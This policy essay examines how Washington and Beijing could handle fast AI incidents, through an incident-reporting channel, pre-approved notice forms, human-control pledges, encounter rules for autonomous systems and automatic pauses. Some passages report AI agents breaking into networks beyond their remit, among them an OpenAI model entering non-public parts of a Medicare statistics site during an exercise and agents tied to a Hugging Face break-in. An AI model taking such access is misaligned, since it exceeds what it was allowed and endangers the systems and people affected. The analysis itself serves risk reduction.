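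| It continues during the silence | The disruption of shipping in 1996; the detention of the American crew in 2001; an attack that locks a port's data | Drones and ships that keep firing; software that keeps destroying backups; a long power cut that kills patients |

The Hainan crisis appears in three places because the same collision killed a pilot, stranded an aircraft and led to the detention of 24 people. The Belgrade bombing is simpler to place, although the crowd outside the American embassy could also have caused permanent harm. The Taiwan Strait crisis belongs in the lower left because ships and aircraft could return to their usual routes after the exercises, but the disruption lasted as long as China continued them.

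#### Reversible harm that has stopped

In these cases, diplomacy can still take days or even weeks. American troops nearly boarded a Chinese ship in 2026. If they had gone aboard, found no nuclear parts and left without hurting anyone, the incident would probably have been one of these cases, and Washington could have apologised and paid for the delay.

The public heard about the operation only when CNN published its account on 18 September, according to The Straits Times. Xi was due in Washington six days later.

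The main danger is that the victim may not know the harm has stopped. Everyone could see the American plane on the runway in 2001, but Pakistan could not see that India had shut down its missile systems. Similarly, a government that has just removed an AI agent from its networks may not know whether another is still inside. Quickly telling the victim that the system is off would be valuable even if the cause were still unknown.

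#### Permanent harm that has stopped

Diplomacy is still possible after people have died. China and the United States could not undo the deaths in Belgrade, so they negotiated over money, an investigation and the wording of apologies.

Once the software has stopped firing, the danger comes mostly from people who want revenge, and it depends heavily on how many have died and whether the act looks deliberate. If a ship's AI killed several American sailors in one burst, a president might have days to respond. But if it sank an aircraft carrier with thousands aboard, the public might demand retaliation that afternoon.

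#### Reversible harm that continues

Leaders can still negotiate in these cases, but waiting does harm. Washington could tolerate the detention in 2001 partly because an American general had seen the crew. An attack that locks a port's data is also tolerable at first, because staff can process some cargo by hand while officials negotiate. After a few days, though, medicine or fuel may run out.

The victim often has more control over the timetable than the diplomats do. Hugging Face moved its incident into the top row by removing the intruder itself. A government with good backups and spare equipment could also contain the damage, then take its time identifying the culprit. Without them, its leaders might have to respond before they knew who was responsible.

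#### Permanent harm that continues

None of the three historical crises centred on destruction or killing that continued while governments negotiated, so the history of 1996–2001 provides little reassurance about incidents of that kind. If autonomous ships and drones are still destroying each other, or an attack is still killing patients in hospitals without power, the response cannot wait for days. A local commander, a supervisor or an automatic pause has to stop the harm before governments work out a settlement.

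Governments can still negotiate a settlement after a fast incident, even one that leads to war. The United States and China fought each other in Korea from 1950, and the war ended in an armistice in 1953. But the chance to negotiate later is a poor measure of success. A flash war might end quickly because both sides had destroyed everything within range, and diplomats would then have time to negotiate only after far more people had died.

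Some incidents are hard to classify as reversible or permanent. An intruder in a nuclear command network, the case that worries the experts in AsiaOne's report, may have done no harm yet but could do permanent harm at any moment. Leaders who feel secure can treat the intrusion as reversible and investigate, but leaders who fear losing their nuclear forces may act as if permanent harm has already begun.

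An incident can also change boxes. Stopping an attack moves it up a row, and killing someone moves it to the right. A fast attack is most damaging when it kills someone before anyone has had the chance to stop it.

### Could faster contact make things worse?

Delay helped in past crises, so it is reasonable to worry about losing it. In the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first few days and later dropped them. The AI Frontiers commentary cites this as evidence that leaders tend to fix on early ideas that hours of argument would expose as bad. Beijing's refusal to take an early call from Clinton in 1999 may have helped in a similar way.

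Uncertainty about how a crisis ended can also help settle it. Sameer Lalwani, who wrote the USIP analysis, notes that nobody had a clear and authoritative account of how the 2019 crisis ended. Indian officials could say that their missile threats had forced Pakistan to release the pilot, while Pakistani military insiders could say that American pressure had made India back down. Both sides could claim victory and stop, which would have been harder with a shared record of every threat and reply.

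Lalwani warns that two governments that both believe they won may take the same risks again. Fast communication could also encourage risk-taking, which is one of Beijing's objections to hotlines.

These are good reasons not to rush a settlement or a call between presidents, but much weaker reasons for silence. The delay in the Cuban missile crisis was useful because officials spent it arguing with one another, which they could have done while exchanging messages with Moscow. Pakistan's restraint in 2022 came from examining the missile and the surrounding situation, not from India's failure to call, which gave Pakistan a reason to keep its forces on alert.

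When officials stay silent, other people can also spread false statements in their name. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander announcing a nuclear alert spread on social media faster than intelligence services could check it, according to the Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department body. The center adds that such a fake can do harm even if nobody believes it, because uncertainty alone can make caution look like weakness. A prompt denial from the real commander would have given Indian officials something to check, though they might have doubted that too.

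The objection is strongest when the first message contains a guess. If India had telephoned within ten minutes and blamed a technical malfunction, it would later have had to change its story, and Pakistan might have concluded that India had lied. Arguing about fault on the first day was also a mistake in 2001. A first message can avoid both problems by leaving out the cause. Jiang of Fudan University suggests that a government could say that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Of these, "still under investigation" is the safest in the first hour.

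A fast channel can also leave time for careful replies. The first hotline between Washington and Moscow carried written messages by telegraph, partly so that each side could read them carefully before replying. The United States and China could exchange a short notice within minutes and still spend ten days negotiating an apology.

Faster contact could still do harm if one government used it to make threats or false promises. A deliberate attacker would also want the victim to believe that the attack was accidental, so the victim would want some sign that the harm was stopping, as Pakistan had when no second missile arrived. If attacks continued after a message calling them accidental, the message might make the victim angrier than silence would have.

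Beijing might struggle to send even a short notice quickly, because its officers would need approval for the wording, and saying "we have switched it off" would admit that the system was China's.

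## Channels, rules and automatic pauses that could buy time

Chinese officers need approval from above before they can tell a foreign military anything of substance, which can take a day or more. One way to avoid this delay is for leaders to give approval before a crisis starts, by agreeing on the wording of a message, on what their forces will not do, or on when software must stop and wait for a person. Washington and Beijing have begun to work on messages and rules, but they have no known agreement on automatic pauses.

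| Remedy | What it would do to the stages of a crisis | Would it work if nobody answered a call? |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident channel | Bring first contact forward and shorten fact-finding | Partly, if written messages still got through |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Keep the internal decision with people | Yes |
| Ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems | Prevent an especially frightening kind of incident | Yes |
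| Agreement on autonomous incidents | Prevent or slow the incident, then shorten fact-finding | Yes for the rules of conduct, no for the reporting |
| Automatic pause | Interrupt the incident while the later stages catch up | Yes |

None of these measures would speed up a settlement much, because the two governments would still have to agree on wording that both could defend at home, as they did in 2001.

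### The AI incident channel

The 2026 talks began with a narrower aim. At the Beijing summit in May, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent described a planned protocol to stop criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful AI models, according to Lawder (2026) in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. By September, economic officials from the two countries were in New York discussing early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News in *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) contrasts the talks with Trump's public rejection of AI guardrails at the time.

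Trump and Xi agreed on the channel during Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. Each government published its own text, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In the American text, the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text is almost identical but refers to AI incidents. The two governments also set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next round due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one.

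SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but Beijing kept to "AI" in its own text. The difference is mostly a matter of taste, but it could cause trouble for a duty officer who has to decide whether a drone with faulty navigation software counts as an "SI incident".

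Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that each government would report incidents involving its own models. A system's owner is the right party to reassure the victim, but it may be the last to know that anything is wrong. OpenAI, for example, took nine days to connect its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face. The channel would be more useful if the victim could also use it to ask whether the other side's system was involved.

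Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The published results contain nothing new about the channel. In the Chinese account, Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control (Xinhua, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). The next day, Bessent described a separate understanding about military AI. It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

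#### What is still missing

Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel or during what hours, what kind of incident requires an alert, or whether the side that receives one has to reply. There is no known announcement that the channel has opened.

The threshold for giving notice will be hard to set. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries share neither criteria for giving notice nor an understanding of how to respond to it. As a result, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A case from June 2026 shows the difficulty. During an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If the website had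 been Chinese, an official in Washington might reasonably have considered this trivial, while an official in Beijing might have wanted to know within the hour that an American AI was inside a government system.

Reporting every such case could make the serious ones easy to miss, but a high threshold would leave out incidents that look minor to the owner and alarming to the victim. A workable rule might depend on where the system acted and whether it was still running. An agent that had entered a foreign government's network without permission and was still running would then always require an alert, even if it had done little damage.

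It is also unclear whether the channel covers military systems, though it seems to be mainly civilian. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, has talked about models rather than weapons, and economic officials discussed the idea before the summit. ABC News also lists a memorandum on military crisis communications as a separate result of the September summit.

The two militaries agreed to sign that memorandum "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent: Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). In mid-November the Russian magazine *Profile*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that disagreements within the US administration were slowing the talks. It is unclear whether the two sides have signed since. Their officers met in Washington on 2–3 November and discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to an American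 statement reported in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026).

A civilian line might be enough for an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, but it would work poorly for a clash between drones. Holliday knows of no way for messages to the Foreign Ministry to reach China's Central Military Commission in the first hours, and a message to an economic ministry could easily get stuck too. The two governments would need either to connect the AI channel to the military one or to state clearly which line to use for each kind of incident.

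### Messages that a duty officer could send

The text-based Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 is a better model for a US–China crisis channel than a telephone line between leaders. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators staffed the link around the clock and exchanged test messages every hour. Nobody had to answer a foreign leader on the spot, which suits a political system where speaking without authorization can end an official's career.

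In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres, offices in each capital that send notices of missile launches and other military activities in standard formats. An officer fills in the details instead of composing a diplomatic message. The same approach could work for AI incidents if leaders in Washington and Beijing approved a few forms in peacetime, so that a duty officer could send one without seeking further approval. This is close to Hermann's "reflexive" decision.

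The forms below are an illustration, not a published proposal.

| Form | What the officer fills in | What the form leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | When the message arrived | Whether its contents are true, and whether a reply will follow |
| Question | What a system is doing, where, and since when | Who owns it |
| Stop notice | Which types of system have stopped, where, and when | Whether one of them caused the incident |
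| Holding message | When to expect the next message | Everything about the cause |

If American officials hear nothing for twelve hours, they cannot tell whether Beijing is deliberating, refusing to talk or unaware that anyone has called. A receipt would at least rule out the last possibility. A computer could send it automatically, so no Chinese officer would have to take responsibility for replying to an American.

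The stop notice needs the most care because it can amount to an admission of responsibility, which broader wording avoids. In 2022 India could have told Pakistan that it had suspended all missile activity in the area. That would have been reassuring without conceding that the missile was Indian. Pakistan would have guessed that it was, but governments often find that easier to accept than an admission.

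China sends notices of this kind when it wants to. In 2009 it and Russia agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, and in September 2024 it warned the United States before testing a long-range missile over the Pacific. But it had planned that test and had time to choose the wording. The calls from the United States that China ignored in 2022 and 2023 came when relations were bad.

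Text and forms do not help when Beijing prefers silence, as Freeman and McFarland think it sometimes does. If Chinese leaders want Washington to worry, they can tell their officers not to use the forms. This is a serious objection to relying on any channel, but it may be weaker for AI accidents than for American surveillance flights. An AI agent could escape from a Chinese company just as easily as from an American one, and then Beijing would be the side that needed to explain what happened.

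A false stop notice could be more dangerous than silence. A government planning an attack might send one to delay the response, or a third party might forge one. Encryption and regular tests make forgery harder, but they cannot stop the sender from lying. The receiver should therefore check the notice against what it can observe. If drones reported to have stopped at 3:10 are still firing at 3:15, the notice is false or the sender has lost control, and the defenders need to act in either case. If the drones have stopped, leaders can use the lull to ask questions. A stop notice should never require the receiver to switch off its defences.

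The people who use the forms also need to understand them. The analysts Godek and Elmgren have proposed a standing dialogue between the two countries, which would be a good place to draft the forms and practise using them. Regular meetings could also settle what each side means by words such as "autonomous" and "serious". Both governments cancel meetings when they are angry, as Beijing did after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, but an agreed form would still exist after a cancelled meeting. That is a good reason to draft the forms first and leave larger subjects for later.

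### Rules that need no call

A rule that both sides already follow can prevent an incident, or limit it while calls between them go unanswered. The best-known such rule on AI is the statement on human control of nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in Lima on 16 November 2024. In a crisis, it would leave each side's internal decision to people.

The statement is short and doesn't provide for inspections. It doesn't specify how much time the human should have, or what AI may do in the warning systems that tell leaders an attack has begun. Under the statement, a president with five minutes to decide and a screen recommending a launch would still count as being in control. Neither country could check the other's launch procedures without seeing some of its most secret systems.

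The lack of inspections matters less here than it would for a limit on missile numbers, because leaders have their own reasons to keep the launch decision for themselves, so neither gains much by cheating. The statement also gives officials in each country something to cite if a colleague proposes an automatic launch system.

#### The Shenzhen pledge

By Bessent's account of Shenzhen, human control would extend to conventional weapons. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He put it more narrowly in the same interview, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

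Taken literally, the broad version would ban the automatic mode of the guns that defend American warships against missiles, and the US Navy is unlikely to give that mode up. The narrow version would allow it and much else, because a fight between two patrol drones is not a major military operation, at least when it starts, and a commander who switches on a fleet's automatic defences is arguably "involved" in whatever they do later.

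In Price and colleagues' fictional flash war, both governments would have kept the narrow version of the pledge, and millions of people would still have died.

It is also unclear what Beijing thinks it agreed to. In the Chinese account, Xi speaks generally about human control of AI and does not mention military operations. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. For now, the pledge is best seen as an American description of a shared aim. It could become more useful if the two militaries agreed on which decisions need a person and how much time that person must have to decide.

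#### Keeping out of nuclear command systems

Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University made proposals about nuclear command systems and cyberattacks in September 2026. The simplest rule in this area would be a mutual promise not to launch cyberattacks on the networks that carry nuclear warnings and orders. If both countries kept it, it would prevent the kind of cyber incident most likely to rush leaders.

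Neither government is likely to stop spying on the other's nuclear forces, and spies need much the same access as saboteurs. Each country's satellites and communication links may serve both its nuclear and conventional forces, so the other's military might see them as legitimate targets in a war over Taiwan.

A narrower promise would be easier to keep. Each side could agree never to send autonomous software into these networks, even if human spies kept trying to get in. The intelligence agencies would lose little, and the promise would rule out the incident that is hardest to explain afterwards, an agent exceeding its instructions inside the system that controls nuclear weapons. The victim often couldn't tell whether a person was steering an intruder, so it could not verify compliance. The rule would still reduce accidents if each government enforced it on its own hackers.

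A rule against entering nuclear networks could also backfire. Officials who find an intruder may now assume that it is routine spying, but under the rule they would have evidence of a broken promise, and perhaps of preparation for war. The rule therefore needs to require each country to explain such incidents. A 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow is a good model. It required each to tell the other immediately about an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war, and the owner of the weapon had to try to make it harmless. An equivalent for AI would require the owner of an agent that had entered a nuclear network to report it and shut it down.

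This may be something to discuss in the dialogue on reducing nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced on 19 November (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). They gave no time frame and made no arms-control commitments. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller, so even agreeing to talk is a small change.

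#### Lonergan's case for confidence-building

Confidence-building measures, such as notices of military exercises and the AI incident channel, make each side's behaviour more predictable without limiting its weapons. Erica Lonergan argues for them in her 2026 essay on AI and stability, although her earlier work found that cyber operations rarely lead to war. The measures require little enough of each side to be worth having even if the danger is unlikely.

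A sceptic would reply that rivals adopt confidence-building measures when relations are already good and abandon them when they are needed. Hu Bo's argument that China, as the weaker side, cannot safely be as open as the United States also applies. Both objections count much more against ambitious measures, such as letting the other side examine military software, than against an agreed definition of an incident, which reveals nothing about anyone's weapons. Kyle Chan, another Brookings scholar, similarly told EconoTimes that cooperation could start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could delay even those.

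### An Incidents at Sea agreement for machines

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft regularly harassed each other, and some collided. The two navies responded with the Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972. It required ships to stay far enough apart to avoid collisions and banned simulated attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing vessel. It also called for advance warning of dangerous exercises. Naval attachés exchanged information about incidents, and officers met every year to review what had gone wrong.

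The agreement did not end the harassment. In 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. But the navies had a routine for dealing with such events as professional matters, so they did not have to work out a new process each time.

American and Chinese ships already have rules for encounters, from one of the agreements of 2014, but those rules assume that there is a crew to follow them. A version for autonomous systems might contain four main rules:

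- An autonomous system keeps a set distance from the other side's crewed ships and aircraft.
- It does not jam or shoot just because a radar is tracking it.
- It identifies itself by radio as uncrewed.
- Its owner reports a loss or malfunction to the other side within an agreed time.

The second rule would have stopped the imaginary fight between an American drone and a Chinese destroyer, because the drone would have recorded the radar signal and moved away. Starting further apart would also give a supervisor time to notice a problem and intervene, since a drone flying at 300 kilometres an hour takes one minute to cover five kilometres and ten minutes to cover fifty.

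The 1972 agreement's negotiators never settled on a minimum distance in metres and left captains to judge what was safe. That approach is hard to apply to software, which needs a specific number. Beijing would probably ask for a large one, to keep American drones away from its coast, and Washington would suspect a disguised exclusion zone. The two sides could instead agree on a low minimum and let each choose its own figure above it. That would give less warning time than a large common distance, but probably more than having no rule.

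Beijing might also refuse because agreeing to rules for safe encounters seems to mean accepting that the encounters are legitimate, and most of them happen near China rather than the United States. The Soviet navy had less reason to object, since by the 1970s it was sailing close to American ships all over the world. China's position may become more like the Soviet one as its drones and ships go further into the Pacific.

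The agreement's big advantage over a promise about nuclear software is that each side can see whether the other is keeping it. An American captain can measure how close a Chinese drone comes and record whether it jams his radar, even though he cannot read its code. Repeated violations would show up within months. The rules would not stop a deliberate attack, but a violation would be a clearer warning than the same behavior is now.

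### Automatic pauses

An automatic pause halts a system when its actions pass a set limit, until a person restarts it. The simplest example is the five-second stop in futures trading during the 2010 crash, though that market restarted by itself. Each military would have to build pauses into its own systems. In the illustrative calculation of escalation risk, a pause after ten exchanges reduced the risk more than contact within an hour did.

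#### What should trigger one

| Trigger | Why it might help | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A set number of attacks or counterattacks | Works at any speed | An opponent can run up the count on purpose |
| A set time without human approval | Prevents long periods of unsupervised action | A fast system can do great harm before the time is up |
| The loss of a vessel, or a sign that people have died | Stops the exchange when the next step is probably most dangerous | Comes after the first serious harm |
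| A broken link to the supervisor | Stops the system when nobody can correct it | An opponent can jam the link |

A designer would probably combine several of these. The existing American rule for weapons that cannot attack as intended would not be enough, because a weapon in a flash war might be doing what its commander intended. The pattern of the whole exchange has to trigger the pause, even if each attack looks justified on its own.

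The pause should stop counterattacks but leave close defence, sensors and communications running, because a ship that switched off its missile defences after ten shots would be exposed to attack. In a cyber incident, the software could keep isolating machines in its own network but would be barred from entering a foreign one, which would break Jiang's chain of misunderstandings.

Close-in defences can make deadly mistakes too, so they would need their own limits. But a gun that fires only at objects about to hit the ship is much less likely to start a war than a missile battery that fires at whoever launched them.

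#### Who restarts the system

Letting the supervisor who is already watching the screen restart the system is easy but risky, because the supervisor may be under fire and have no idea what started the exchange. If restarting takes one click, the pause will probably last only a few seconds. Research on automation bias suggests that the risk is greater if the system recommends its own restart, because people tend to trust automated recommendations.

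Moving the decision to restart up the chain of command gives more time for thought. A regional commander could check whether other units had seen an attack and ask whether the other side had sent a stop notice. This would also cause delay, which would differ between the two countries. If Holliday's retired Chinese officer is right that the chain of command in a crisis has only two nodes, a restart in the Chinese system might require the national leadership, while an American admiral could order one alone. Chinese planners would notice that their forces might stay paused for an hour while the Americans were ready again in five minutes.

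Each military could instead give a named officer one level above the units involved the authority to restart counterattacks. The officer would have to wait a short minimum time and first consider whether people are still in danger, whether the other side has stopped, and whether the first hostile act could have been a malfunction. These questions don't take long, and an officer who cannot answer them has a good reason to leave the counterattacks off.

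#### The fear of an ambush

Commanders will object that an enemy can exploit a pause. An attacker who knew that American systems stopped after ten exchanges could send ten cheap drones to use them up, then launch the real attack. Chinese officers might likewise fear that American missiles would arrive while their own launchers waited for permission to fire. Neither side can inspect the other's software to confirm that it contains a pause, and a government could remove one in an update just before a war.

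Better design could address some of this. A military can announce that it uses pauses but keep the limits secret, or vary them so that an attacker can't know whether the system will stop after five exchanges or fifteen. Close defences stay on during a pause, and people can still order an attack while automatic counterattacks are off, so an ambusher gains minutes at most.

Those minutes could matter a lot to forces that expect the enemy to destroy them on the ground, but they matter less to ships and launchers that can survive the first attack and respond later. Commanders of exposed forces therefore find pauses hardest to accept, because they already feel that they must fire quickly or lose the chance.

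#### Would one side gain by going first?

Suppose that *p* is the probability that a fast exchange began by accident. Let *S* be the harm that a pause prevents in an accident, and *C* the harm that it causes if the attack was deliberate. A country gains from having the pause, even if its rival has none, when

*pS* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

If half of all such exchanges are accidents, the pause is worth having when it prevents more harm in an accident than it causes in an attack. If only one in ten is an accident, it has to prevent more than nine times as much harm as it causes. The case for a pause therefore depends on how common accidents are and how large these two harms are, and nobody knows the real values. The harm prevented could be very large, because it includes wars that neither side wanted. Keeping close defences on during the pause reduces the harm it causes in an attack.

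The case for an automatic pause is also stronger in peacetime than in war, because an isolated burst of fire from a Chinese drone in peacetime is quite likely to be a malfunction. Once a war has started, almost none of the fire is accidental, so a commander should be able to turn the pause off. A long standoff over Taiwan is the difficult case, because that is when an accident could do the most damage and commanders would be most tempted to disable the pause. It would make sense to require the defence secretary, or the Chinese equivalent, to approve turning it off.

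A pause by one side can be enough to stop some fights. If two systems are only reacting to each other, the exchange ends when either stops. It continues if the other system is set to keep attacking regardless. One-sided adoption therefore protects best against fighting that neither leadership intended, and gives no protection against a deliberate attack.

Automatic pauses depend less on trust than most of the other remedies, because Washington or Beijing could adopt one tomorrow without a treaty and without knowing what the other had done. An agreement would still help, because a system that suddenly goes quiet may look as if it is preparing for a larger attack. If the other side knows that pauses exist and receives a stop notice when one begins, it has a more ordinary explanation for the silence.
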